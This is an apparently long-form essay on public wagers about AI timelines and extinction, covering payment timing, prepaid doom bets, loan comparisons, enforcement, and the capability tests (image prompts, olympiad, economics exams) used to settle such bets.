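In January 2025, Vasco Grilo offered a bet in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (2025), and forum members argued about how the wait and the changing value of money affected its fair odds. Grilo planned to give any winnings to animal welfare groups. The bet depended on a question at the forecasting site Metaculus about superintelligent AI, meaning AI that can do any task people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them. If the question resolved by the end of 2028, Grilo would pay $10,000 the following month. Otherwise, he would receive $10,000 in January 2029. Both sums were in January 2025 dollars.

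Grilo stated three conditions under which the bet would be neutral for someone who, like him, meant to donate the winnings. The other party's median date for superintelligence had to be the end of 2028, each side had to be equally likely to pay, and the winner's best opportunities for giving had to be equally good whichever way the bet went. The last two conditions make m equal to 1 in the formula.

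A reader who posts as Pivocajs objected that the bet was bad even for someone with short timelines and selfish goals. Many such people expect superintelligence to go badly. In his simplified version of the terms, he loses either way, because he is dead with $10,000 if superintelligence arrives and pays $10,000 if it doesn't.

Grilo replied that they could choose a later deadline. He gave the example of a bettor with a 60% credence in superintelligence by the deadline. She thinks Grilo would be 80% likely to pay if it came, and she is certain to pay if it didn't. Her average profit is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.08 of the stake, or $800. An 80% chance of being paid has the same effect on this calculation as m = 0.8, which raises the credence needed to break even at even stakes from 50% to about 56%.

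A later deadline works well for small adjustments like this one. Someone with m = 0.1 needs a deadline by which she is 91% sure superintelligence will have arrived. That date may be decades after her median date, and it doesn't exist if she thinks there is more than a 9% chance that superintelligence will never arrive. Even if the date exists, the bet would no longer test whether superintelligence is coming soon. Grilo granted that no date would suit someone pessimistic enough about getting paid.

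Grilo was less willing to concede that donations would lose their value. One reader compared the offer to a bet that nuclear war was about to break out, with the winnings due just after the government told everyone to seek shelter. The reader thought people would already have made most of the important decisions about AI safety by the time Metaculus recognized superintelligence. Grilo thought the Cuban Missile Crisis was a better comparison, because people could still reduce the damage at that point.

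Grilo also argued more generally that if a large funder such as Open Philanthropy thought a dollar did more good in 2025 than it would in 2029, it should already have moved money from 2029 to 2025 until the two were equal. Anyone who expects later donations to be worth less is therefore claiming that the funder has made a mistake. Another commenter answered that Open Philanthropy might not have enough staff to make more good grants immediately. A deeper problem is that moving spending from 2029 to 2025 doesn't move money from worlds without superintelligence to worlds with it. To do that, a funder would have to buy something that pays off in only one of them, such as a bet or shares in an AI company. Well-planned spending could therefore equalize the value of a dollar across years and still leave m far from 1.

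Pivocajs suggested that Grilo pay him $10,000 immediately. If superintelligence had not arrived by January 2029, Pivocajs would return the $10,000 plus x times that amount. Pivocajs wouldn't accept x = 1, which matched the original stakes, but would start to consider x = 0.5. Ignoring interest, the break-even credence for someone with no use for money after superintelligence (m = 0) is 50% at x = 1 and 33% at x = 0.5. At x = 1, early payment gives this person the same threshold that the original offer gave someone with m = 1.

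It also brings back the cost of waiting, but only for the skeptic. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes an earlier bet of this type, in which Grilo paid €10,000 in 2024 and was due €20,000 after the end of 2027. Grilo calculated that, at a 5% annual return over 3.67 years, he needed to get back 1.2 times his money, so the bet made sense to him if he expected to receive at least 60% of what Colbourn had promised.

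In a separate exchange, a forum member asked Grilo for $50,000 immediately and offered to return $75,000, which included interest at 4.5% a year, if AI could not do the job of a typical senior software engineer by 2031. Grilo said that the sum was a large part of his savings and that he expected AI to automate most software engineering by then anyway. He also wanted a higher interest rate, because he thought shares might grow by about 10% a year. At that rate, $50,000 would grow to about $84,000 over the five and a half years, more than the $75,000 he would receive if he won the bet.

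### Shortening the wait and protecting the stakes

The simplest remedy for locked money is to let it earn interest. Suppose a third party holds the $1,500 and the $500 for seven years and invests them at 3.25%, the rate Kalshi was paying when Maresca wrote, and the winner takes the whole fund. If the bettors could have earned 4% elsewhere, the short-timelines bettor needs a credence of about 79% to break even, compared with 98.7% when the money earns nothing. Interest helps less on the exchanges than the advertised rate suggests, because they pay it on a position's current value. Someone who spends $500 on contracts that then lose half their value earns interest on $250.

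An index fund is another place to hold the stakes, and it may suit a bet on AI particularly well. If transformative AI makes companies much more valuable, the fund will be large in the world where the short-timelines side wins, which offsets some of the fall in m. If AI ruins the companies in the fund, the stakes will shrink, which adds to the effect of the fall in m.

Grilo's offer linked the payment to the US consumer price index. If prices rose by 3% a year for four years, the loser would owe about $11,300. Indexing preserves the payment's purchasing power, but it doesn't replace any return above inflation that the money could have earned if it weren't locked up. It also doesn't compensate for the money being worth less to a winner whom AI has already made rich.

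Bettors can also agree that the loser will pay a charity, which can collect and spend the money even if the winner has died or become too rich to care. Grilo described the effect as moving donations from the loser's preferred causes to the winner's. The value of winning then depends on how much a dollar is worth to the charity after transformative AI arrives, which may be almost nothing for a group that tries to make AI safe. The bettor who expects AI soon would do better to name a cause that will still need money, if there is one.

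Besiroglu proposed a way to shorten the wait itself in *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), a month before he and Barnett made their benchmark offer. His procedure lets people bet on a distant event and settle within about five years:

1. The two parties agree on odds for the event and on the size of the bet.
2. Five years later, each privately reports her current odds to a trusted intermediary, who announces both reports at the same moment.
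3. The parties can end the bet there. The payment depends on how far the average of the two reports has moved from the original odds, and in whose favor.
4. Each must accept a further bet with the other at odds based on her own report.
5. If they carry on, they repeat the process every five years until they settle or the event decides the matter.

Suppose Ann buys a contract from Ben for $300 that will pay $1,000 if transformative AI arrives by 2045. Five years later, she reports a 60% probability that it will pay out, and he reports 40%. The average is 50%, which makes the contract worth $500, so Ben pays her the $200 difference.

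Ann could try to get more by reporting 80%, which would raise the average to 60% and her payment by $100. Step 4 is meant to stop this by letting Ben make her buy a second contract at 80%. She thinks that contract is worth 60%, so if it also paid $1,000, she would expect to lose $200 on it. Because the settlement uses an average, an exaggeration raises her payment by only half its size, but she expects to lose the full amount on a second bet of the same size. The second bet therefore has to be at least half as large as the first to remove the incentive to exaggerate. Besiroglu said only that the follow-up bets should be fairly large. He later agreed with a commenter that each party should have to accept either side of them.

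The main attraction for the bettor with short timelines is that she can collect before transformative AI arrives, while money still has its ordinary value. She can do so only if there is some warning. If transformative AI comes suddenly in the fourth year, she wins the bet without having been paid early.

Another commenter, Dagon, thought the procedure would fail because people who disagree about such a question often consider each other irrational, and their views may not converge in the next five years. He recommended looking for near-term events that they predict differently. MichaelStJules found a subtler flaw. In the example, suppose that Ann put the probability at 60% and Ben at 20% from the start, and that neither ever changes their mind. The average of their honest reports is 40%, so Ben owes Ann $100 although nobody has learned anything, only because the starting figure of 30% favored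 her. Besiroglu answered that in any bet the party with the more favorable odds expects to earn more. That is true, but in an ordinary bet the event eventually decides who gets the money. Ann and Ben could remove the problem by starting at 40%, the midpoint of their real credences, if each were willing to tell the other their credence.

### Stakes other than money

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster with short timelines, decided that he wanted to bet for knowledge and help he could get soon, rather than money. In *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (2020), he asked for opinions on three deals with people who had longer timelines. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who expected to be one of those people, replied to each proposal.

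In the deal about public credit, Kokotajlo would pay someone now, and if that person later moved substantially toward his view, they would publicly admit that he had been right and give him a platform. Kokotajlo saw that the person he paid would also judge whether their view had moved, and would have a reason to decide that it hadn't. Shah was willing to accept, but said he would probably give the credit anyway if Kokotajlo asked. Kokotajlo concluded that the deal suited only people who wouldn't acknowledge him without a bet but would honestly acknowledge him with one, which he called "perhaps a narrow band of people".

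Under the more ambitious deal, which was about working hours, the other party would spend a percentage of her working time for five years on projects that Kokotajlo chose. He would then spend the same percentage of his time on projects she chose for the rest of his life. Kokotajlo would get help in the years he thought mattered most, and if he was right about AI, the hours he owed afterwards would matter little to him. Nobody would need to rule on whether transformative AI had arrived.

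Shah refused because he doubted that either of them could do good research on ideas they didn't believe in. He guessed that he would have 10 to 100 times less impact on a project he wasn't excited about. Even at the low end, his work for Kokotajlo would have only a tenth of its usual value, and he thought the work Kokotajlo did for him in return would be similarly unproductive. Kokotajlo agreed, and had already suspected that the deal would work only between people who respected each other's work and could collaborate.

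The third proposal was to pay for a recorded two-hour conversation about timelines, with a right to a second one later. Kokotajlo hoped the other person would change her mind sooner than otherwise, and he might learn something too. Shah said he would charge $1,000 an hour for something with no impact, so four hours would cost at most $4,000. He didn't expect either of them to adopt the other's position, since he had rarely seen a conversation change what people did when they disagreed that much. Kokotajlo said he might pay, especially if he could count it toward his donations for the year, but Shah would not promise to donate the money.

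Kokotajlo may not have needed to pay. Shah added that he would probably have the conversation for free in a month or two, because people working on AI safety ought to understand each other's views. Neel Nanda, another skeptic of short timelines, also offered to talk and said he didn't care about the money.

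## How can anyone bet on human extinction?

A person who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect on an ordinary bet, because if she wins, she will be dead when the money is due. A prepaid bet gets around this by having the optimist pay the pessimist at the start. She pays him back a larger sum if people are still alive at the deadline, and otherwise she has had the use of his money until the end.

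Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, published in January 2017, gives the terms of one such bet. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200 if "nonaligned AI," roughly AI that pursues its own goals outside human control, has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. The $200 rises with US consumer prices, and they would agree on another measure of inflation if the official index disappeared or lost all credibility.

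### Deciding whether the world has ended

Yudkowsky wrote the terms, and most of them define what counts as the end of the world. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. He had been willing to make complete extinction the test, but Yudkowsky didn't want survivors in mine shafts to count. The test is easy to apply, but Caplan would win in some outcomes that Yudkowsky would consider catastrophic. If an AI seized the planet in 2029 and kept a few thousand people in a reserve, Yudkowsky would owe the $200.

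If nobody is left on the surface, the winner depends on the cause. Yudkowsky wins if AI outside human control is using most of the resources that humanity could one day have reached in space for purposes of little human value. In an unclear case, a third party would look mainly at what had happened to those resources, because they are what Yudkowsky cares about. Caplan wins if somebody in control of the AI deliberately used it to end the world, but not if somebody built an AI and just turned it loose. Under the terms, the world has not ended if people seem to be walking around as usual and nobody definitely knows of anything like AGI, even if everyone might be living in a simulation or an AI might be deceiving them.

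Most of these distinctions make no financial difference to Caplan. He said he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect in any of those cases. The clause about heirs matters more in practice over thirteen years. Caplan's heirs can collect if he dies, and Yudkowsky's main heir takes on the debt if he or she inherits more than $200 from Yudkowsky.

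The bet began partly as a joke. In a comment under Caplan's original post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan kept winning. So he wanted Caplan to bet that the world would survive. He added that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance".

### How the two sides should calculate

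Let R be the repayment as a multiple of the first payment, T the wait in years, and r the yearly return that the optimist could earn elsewhere after inflation. Let d be the chance that the pessimist fails to pay even though the world survives. If the optimist's credence in extinction is p, he gets back (1 − p)(1 − d)R on average for each dollar he hands over. An investment would have turned the dollar into (1 + r)^T. He gains from the bet if

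(1 − p)(1 − d)R > (1 + r)^T.

In Caplan's bet R is 2 and T is about 13. A dollar growing at 5.5% a year doubles in 13 years, so he breaks even at r = 5.5% if he ignores both extinction and default. He therefore described the deal as "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%." He thought it highly unlikely that rates would rise that far, but still vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

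At a 2% return, the dollar would grow to only $1.29, so Caplan gains if his chance of being repaid is above 65%. He could have put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 30% and still expected a profit, as long as he trusted Yudkowsky to pay. His $100 bet is therefore weak evidence for his stated view that the worry is "fanciful."

The bet may not be evidence of how likely Caplan thinks extinction is. The formula treats the return on the investment as certain, but Caplan couldn't spend his savings after the end of the world either. If he would otherwise have left the $100 in a fund until 2030, then (1 − p) belongs on both sides and cancels. That leaves (1 − d)R > (1 + r)^T, which depends on interest and default. His credence in extinction matters only if he would otherwise have spent the money before the world could end.

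Similarly, the pessimist's credence in extinction doesn't affect whether she should choose the bet or an ordinary loan. The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world. Suppose a pessimist can get $1 now either by promising $2 in a prepaid bet or by taking a loan that will grow to $1.50. If her credence in extinction is 90%, the bet costs her 20 cents on average and the loan 15 cents. If her credence is 10%, they cost her $1.80 and $1.35. The loan is a quarter cheaper in both cases, so she should prefer it.

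Yudkowsky's terms were probably worse than an ordinary loan's. At 6% interest, a $100 loan grows to $213 in 13 years. The bet's $200 repayment rises with inflation, so it will be about $259 if inflation averages 2% a year. The loan is cheaper if inflation averages more than about 0.5%.

Her credence does affect whether she should bet at all. Suppose she has used up her cheaper loans and will spend the money she receives before any extinction. By the same reasoning as for the optimist, she gains if her credence is above 1 − (1 + r)^T / R, where r is now the return on her own savings. With R = 2 and r = 2%, the threshold for the 2017 bet is 35%.

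A prepaid bet can also differ from a loan by making repayment depend on more than survival. One of Caplan's readers reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in return for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives it. A borrower has to repay a loan if the world survives, but Yudkowsky has to pay this reader only if such an AI has also been created. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky expects to gain if he puts the chance of that combination below 1%. Someone could put it that low because they think such an AI would almost certainly be fatal, or because they doubt that anyone will ever build one.

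### Colbourn's bets

Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, has made three prepaid bets or close equivalents. When he arranged the first in 2024, he thought AGI was at most five years away and put the chance of doom at about 90% if it arrived. His opponent was Grilo, who put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year.

Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organization that Grilo chooses. Grilo assumed that shares return 5% a year, so the €10,000 would otherwise have grown to about €12,000. To break even, he needed at least a 60% chance of being paid, which required both that humanity survive and that Colbourn keep his word. Grilo put the chance of extinction at almost zero, so his main risk was that Colbourn wouldn't pay. He expected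 to receive 90%, or €18,000, and counted the €8,000 above his original payment as extra money for animal charities. Compared with investing in shares, however, his expected gain was closer to €6,000.

Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay, so his expected repayment, ignoring interest, was equal to the €10,000 he had raised. He also thought that €10,000 would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than twice that amount in 2028. He would have preferred a deadline five years away, but accepted an earlier one to get the first bet of its kind agreed.

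*Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes a similar arrangement made in March 2025. The forum member bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch, and Colbourn promised him two payments, each due only if more than a billion humans are alive at the time. In 2026, Colbourn also made a bet with Caplan on the 2017 terms, with $250 instead of $100 and the same 2030 deadline.

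| Bet | Paid first | Owed later, before inflation | Real interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in January 2030 | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 21% |
| bruce and Colbourn, 2025 | $5,000 | $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028 | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in January 2030 | at least 19% |

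The last column gives the yearly interest rate the pessimist would pay if the bet were a loan. bruce considered his odds worse than Grilo's, because he stands to receive only one and a half times what he paid. But his rate is almost the same as Grilo's, because the first payment was due after only 16 months.

Caplan noted that he would now double his money in less than four years, a much better deal than the original. He thought people worried about AI should take the opposite view, because AI had advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected. But the shorter wait requires the danger to have grown much more than his remark suggests. Ignoring interest, a pessimist who promises to repay double needs to believe that extinction by the deadline is 50% likely. That works out to a risk of about 5% a year over 13 years, or about 16% a year over four.

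### Should Colbourn have borrowed instead?

Zach Stein-Perlman, another forum member, told Colbourn he had made a bad bet. He argued that, given Colbourn's own beliefs, it would have been strictly better to borrow the €10,000, give it to PauseAI, and repay about €15,000 four years later. Stein-Perlman saw the market for four-year personal loans as the market for this bet. He added that Colbourn could have donated €10,000 of his own, and that if Colbourn didn't have it, Grilo should worry about whether Colbourn would have €20,000 in 2028.

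Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He had substantial assets, including a house in Manchester that he rented out, but had failed to get a mortgage on the house. He could borrow through Aave, a service that makes loans against cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest. But he had no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15% over the next five years, and he might lose the cryptocurrency if the service failed.

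His explanation accounts for why he didn't use a bank, but the Aave loan still looks cheaper than the bet. A €10,000 loan would grow to about €14,200 by January 2028 at 10% interest, or about €16,700 at 15%. Under the bet he would owe €20,000 plus inflation. The extra cost bought him a loan from Grilo with no security, whereas Aave can sell a borrower's cryptocurrency if its price falls far enough.

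Stein-Perlman also suggested borrowing through investments. Someone with $20,000 in shares could sell them, set aside $10,000 to spend or give away, and use the other $10,000 plus borrowed money to buy back $20,000 of shares. Colbourn correctly objected that a 50% fall in the market would wipe out the position. Such a fall might happen when the world was in no danger.

Grilo thought a pessimist should take both the cheaper loans and the bet, borrowing from banks until another loan would cost as much as the bet, and then betting as well. This is sound advice for someone who can put more money to good use, and it weakens the claim that a prepaid bet can never make sense. But Colbourn also wanted to show publicly how serious he was, which a loan would not have done, and he hoped the attention would persuade others to take the danger seriously. He would have preferred an opponent who dismissed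 the danger completely to one from his own community.

### Securing the repayment

By the time of Grilo's bet, Colbourn had been offering similar terms on X for nearly a year. He was willing to bet up to $250,000, but had found one taker, for about $30. After Grilo announced their agreement, several forum members offered to bet against Colbourn, one for up to six figures. The main obstacle was then guaranteeing that he would pay.

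A sincere pessimist may be less likely to repay, because the surer she is that the world will end, the less reason she has to keep money for the repayment. Readers pointed this out to both Caplan and Grilo. One of Grilo's commenters added that a pessimist who unexpectedly survived to 2028 might decide the money was better spent on preventing extinction than on paying her debt. Colbourn rejected this, saying that he put the chance of doom at around 60% and would honor the bet even at 90%, because willingness to damage shared trust for short-term gain had helped create the danger from AI. Grilo expected the risk to look much the same in 2028 as in 2024, so he saw no reason for Colbourn to become desperate.

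Colbourn preferred to offer his reputation, which he valued more than the sums involved. Reputation suits a prepaid bet because the pessimist gives up nothing before the deadline and can lose her reputation only if the world survives, which is also the only case in which she owes money. But it offers little protection to a stranger, and Colbourn acknowledged that he couldn't expect people to take his word.

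Colbourn's house seemed a more solid guarantee, and one forum member was willing to stake up to $10,000 if a building secured the debt. But Colbourn had heard from someone who had consulted a lawyer that a court probably wouldn't enforce such a contract. Another commenter suggested writing it as an ordinary five-year loan with no mention of extinction, since no one would be left to repay it after extinction anyway. The rules on mortgages and excessive interest might then apply, as Colbourn was offering to repay double after five years, or about 15% a year. In many places a lender would also struggle to force the sale of someone's home. The template that bruce shared instead presents Colbourn's side as a conditional promise of a gift, although bruce, who is not a lawyer, doesn't claim that a court would certainly enforce it.

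The two parties could instead have a third party hold the pessimist's money in escrow until the deadline, but they would have to trust that third party. Colbourn kept much of his wealth in cryptocurrency, which a program on a blockchain could hold instead, but he would have to lock up far more than he owed in case its price collapsed.

The pessimist can't gain from the bet, whatever she believes about AI, if she has to guarantee repayment with cash in escrow. Suppose she has $20,000, accepts $10,000 from an optimist, and puts her own $20,000 in escrow. She now has $10,000 to spend. Without betting, she could have spent $10,000 of her own money and kept the other $10,000. The two plans give her the same result if the world ends, but if it survives, the bet leaves her with nothing and the other plan leaves her with $10,000.

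The argument is weaker when the security is something she can use but can't easily sell, such as the house she lives in. It also changes if her investments grow quickly. Colbourn expected to keep about half his wealth for the years after the deadline, since he thought he had about a 50% chance of reaching them. Someone in his position could sell €10,000 of investments now instead of taking the bet and repaying €20,000 later. Taking the bet is better only if those investments more than double by the deadline, after inflation. Colbourn hoped his would, because he held cryptocurrency and shares in start-ups. If they did, he could profit from Grilo's money even if he was wrong about AI. Stein-Perlman had allowed for this case, but described it as a bet on high investment returns and "not really on doom."

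### Would a sincere pessimist borrow heavily?

Prepaid bets resemble loans, and Caplan concludes from this that anyone who took the pessimistic view seriously would obviously borrow massively to enjoy the last few years. He has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be doing so.

Economic theory supports the direction of his argument. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models people who face both their own deaths and the extinction of humanity. In every scenario, the risk of extinction makes them more impatient to consume. People can partly offset the risk of their own deaths by having children, but this doesn't help with extinction because their children would die too.

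Evidence from the Cold War also links fear of war to lower saving. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50%. By 1989 the share had fallen to 29%. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) analyzed telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who reported more fear of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, even after the analysis adjusted for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990) compared twenty wealthy countries in the early 1980s. A 10% larger share of people who thought a world war likely was associated with a private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower.

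The second estimate is suspiciously large, and the twenty countries differ in many ways besides how much their people fear war. Still, both studies suggest that people who expect a catastrophe save less. That is a much smaller change than the borrowing Caplan has in mind, but few people would conclude that half of all Americans were insincere about war in 1983 because they hadn't borrowed all they could.

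How much a sincere pessimist should change her spending depends heavily on her credence in extinction. Suppose she has a fixed sum to divide between the years before a deadline and an equally long period after it, that money earns no interest, and that doubling her spending would be worth the same to her in either period. If her credence in extinction is q, she should spend a share of 1 / (2 − q) before the deadline. That is 50% if she is certain to survive, 53% at a credence of 10%, 71% at 60% and 91% at 90%. At 10% she would hardly behave differently from someone certain to survive, but at 90% she should spend almost everything before the deadline, and would have to borrow to do it if most of her lifetime income still lay in the future.

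Caplan's test is therefore fairest to people who are nearly certain of extinction. *You can't really bet on doom* retells the psychologist Paul Bloom's story of a computer scientist who put the chance of human extinction within about ten years at 99%. When Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, the computer scientist avoided the question. Bloom suspected that the belief had no effect on how the man lived.

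Even someone who puts the probability at 99% may be unable to borrow massively. Lenders want income or collateral, and hardly anyone will make a large unsecured loan that falls due in fifteen years. Colbourn couldn't get a bank loan while offering to repay twice what he received. Some people have borrowed as Caplan asks, but on a smaller scale. Kokotajlo said that because he expected AI soon, his family hadn't paid off its student loans and he had bought a car on the longest financing available instead of paying cash. He would have accepted a cheap $10,000 loan if someone had offered it, but he hadn't gone looking for one.

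The chance of being wrong also makes heavy borrowing dangerous. If the catastrophe comes two years later than a pessimist predicted, she has to repay her debts before it happens. One commenter imagined a 95% chance that the universe will disappear overnight, and argued that it makes sense to plan for the other 5%, because plans only matter if the universe survives. In that case, people will want their retirement savings. This argument goes too far for someone who expects to live several more years, since spending before the end has value too. But it is a good reason not to take on debts that would ruin her if she survived.

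It is also unclear what she should spend the money on. Someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction needs projects that more money would improve. One forum member argued that donors already had too few worthwhile projects to fund, even if AI was coming soon. The same person had taken a pay cut of at least $100,000 in 2022 to work on the risk, and had increased personal spending. Colbourn thought PauseAI could use the money well, so he had a reason to borrow that this forum member lacked. A career change may be stronger evidence of sincerity than a loan, because a person who gives up salary loses it whether or not the world survives.

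*You can't really bet on doom* gives social pressure as the most important reason AI pessimists don't spend heavily. Society has no established plan for people who expect the world to end, as it does for people who expect to grow old. A campaigner who emptied her pension for a farewell tour would look less credible to the officials she was trying to persuade. The essay also cites research showing that people who learn they are about to die change their spending surprisingly little, apart from medical costs and some moderate changes in donations and investments. If a fatal diagnosis doesn't lead most people to spend heavily, an AI pessimist's failure to do so is weak evidence that she doesn't believe what she says.

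### Betting on protective policies

Another proposal is to bet on policies that would make extinction less likely, such as a moratorium on new data centers or an agreement on advanced AI between the United States and China. The pessimist bets that the policy will be adopted. If it is, she wins the bet and is more likely to live long enough to use the money.

Suppose the market gives a moratorium a 10% chance, so a bettor can stake $100 to win $900. She expects an 80% chance of survival with the moratorium and 40% without it, and money is useless to her if she dies. A dollar she wins is then worth twice as much to her as a dollar she loses, so she breaks even if the moratorium has about a 5% chance of happening, rather than 10%. If she thinks the chance is between 5% and 10%, she should expect to benefit from a bet that would lose money on average for someone who expected to survive either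 way.

This works only for money she would otherwise have saved. If she would have spent the $100 straight away, she gives up its full value in exchange for $1,000 that she can use only if the moratorium happens and she survives. Her break-even credence is then 12.5%, so the bet is less attractive to her than to an ordinary bettor.

Someone who wants to spend her winnings on reducing the risk also can't be sure which side of the bet to take, because it is hard to know when money will be most useful. A dollar may do little if excellent policies have already passed or if no policy has any chance, and may do the most when a weak policy has narrowly passed or failed. By betting that a moratorium will pass, she also gives her opponent a small financial reason to work against it. Even if such bets became common, they would reveal little about extinction, because a person who thinks AI is safe can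 also expect a moratorium to pass.

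## Which tests of AI capability can settle a bet?

Caplan and Yudkowsky will hardly need an expert to settle their bet on whether people will still be on Earth in 2030, but a bet on how capable AI has become needs a test. With a good test, outsiders can check the result, AI passes only if it has the ability in dispute, and the result arrives while the answer still matters.

These demands conflict. Anyone can check a model's answers to published questions. But a developer can train the model on them, so a pass may not show that it has the ability being tested. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but then outsiders have to trust whoever keeps them. A year of good work as an economist would be better evidence than an exam, but it takes longer to observe, and people would disagree about whether the work was good.

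Five pairs of bettors have made different compromises:

| Bettors | What the side expecting faster progress needs | Stakes | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil, 2002 | A computer passes a Turing test by 2029 | $20,000 in total | Pending |
| Scott Alexander and Vitor, 2022 | An image generator gets three of five scenes right in June 2025 | $100 each | Alexander won |
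| Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2022 | AI wins olympiad gold by 2025 | No money | Yudkowsky won |
| Caplan and Barnett, 2023 | AI gets an A on five of six economics exams by January 30, 2029 | $500 each | Pending |
| Marcus and Brundage, 2024 | AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027 | $2,000 against $20,000 | Pending |

### Five pictures and a medal

In 2022, image generators could draw the objects in a request but often combined them wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 might put the lipstick on the astronaut. The blogger Scott Alexander expected further research to fix this soon. Vitor, one of his readers, thought a real solution might require AI as capable as a human, and they made a bet.

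Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of the bet. On June 1, 2025, the best image generator would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts, such as a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. To win, Alexander needed at least one picture that was "correct in every particular" for each of three prompts. If the two men disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

Three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander (2022) claimed victory, counting three successes among pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers protested, so Edwin Chen of the data-labeling company Surge had professional labelers grade the same pictures. They accepted only one. They thought the bell on a llama's tail looked more like a globe, the farmer was unconvincing and the red basketball was orange. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

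Chen's team graded a newer model in January 2024 and counted two successes. Traders had given Alexander a 62% chance of winning by then, and some were furious. In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a reader scored Google's Imagen 3 pictures four out of five. After the bet had ended, Alexander gave Imagen 3's pictures from December 2024 only three. The argument ended when ChatGPT's 4o model drew all five scenes correctly at the first attempt, on June 1, 2025. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

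The bettors required each picture to be "correct in every particular" but didn't say how orange a ball could be and still count as red. They could have split each prompt into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the bell is attached to the tail, and had several people who didn't know about the bet answer them.

Allowing ten attempts per prompt also made the test easier than it sounds. A model that gets each scene right in only one picture out of ten has about a 65% chance of producing at least one correct picture for a given prompt (1 − 0.9^10). It would therefore have had about a 77% chance of succeeding on at least three prompts, which was enough to win the bet.

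In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered combining parts into wholes. The prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them. When Marcus asked the same model for a new scene with a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a bicycle without wheels, it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

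Training on the five prompts can't explain all the improvement, because Marcus also found that the model could draw a new scene about as difficult as the originals. But Alexander showed it failing on a longer request. The bet therefore seems to have detected real progress but not mastery. To test mastery, the bettors could have agreed in advance only on the type and length of the prompts, asked Gwern to write new ones on the day of the test, and required a success rate of, say, 90% over a hundred pictures.

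The International Mathematical Olympiad avoids the problem of published questions because its organizers write new ones every year. Christiano and Yudkowsky bet credit, not money, on whether AI would win gold there. They agreed that Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" if it did, because he had given it a 16% chance, twice Christiano's 8%. If AI failed, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, because he had put the chance of failure at 92% and Yudkowsky had put it at 84%. Some readers of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought a full bit was too much credit for forecasts that neither man had spent much time on.

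They also worried that AI might win gold only because the problems happened to suit computers. Some problems that are hard for people can be solved with routine algebra that a computer can do quickly. One reader, who had served on the jury of another mathematics competition, thought a specialized program might have scored 35 points on the five easiest problems of the 2015 olympiad while being nowhere near able to solve the sixth. AI also had four chances, from 2022 to 2025, and one favorable exam would be enough.

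Christiano had also given AI a 4% chance of solving an exam paper's hardest problem. In 2025, the Google and OpenAI models both reached the gold standard but, as Epoch AI reported, missed the same problem, which was much harder than the others. Someone betting on AI that year would have won a bet on gold and lost a bet on the hardest problem.

The standard of evidence for a win could also have been stricter. Christiano said in a comment on Manifold that he would accept a credible public announcement that an AI built before July 15, 2025 had solved enough problems. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* required the AI to meet the same time limits as human contestants and the result to be reported within a month. The time limits would have excluded a system that took three days, as Google's did in 2024. A bettor who distrusts companies' announcements could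 also require grading by the olympiad's own coordinators, which Google obtained and OpenAI did not.

### Exams, conversations and prizewinning books

Caplan's bet with Barnett also relies on new questions. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan agreed to give his six most recent midterm exams to an AI of Barnett's choice. The AI may take each exam once, and Caplan will grade its answers on the scale he uses for students. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, who can replace that exam with an earlier one.

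Caplan made the bet after ChatGPT got a D on his labor economics midterm. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies overpromise and underdeliver. Three months later, he reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 had scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He wondered whether the model had trained on his blog post about the exam, though friends assured him it had not. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) then gave GPT-4 an exam from a course he had never taught before, and it got the top score.

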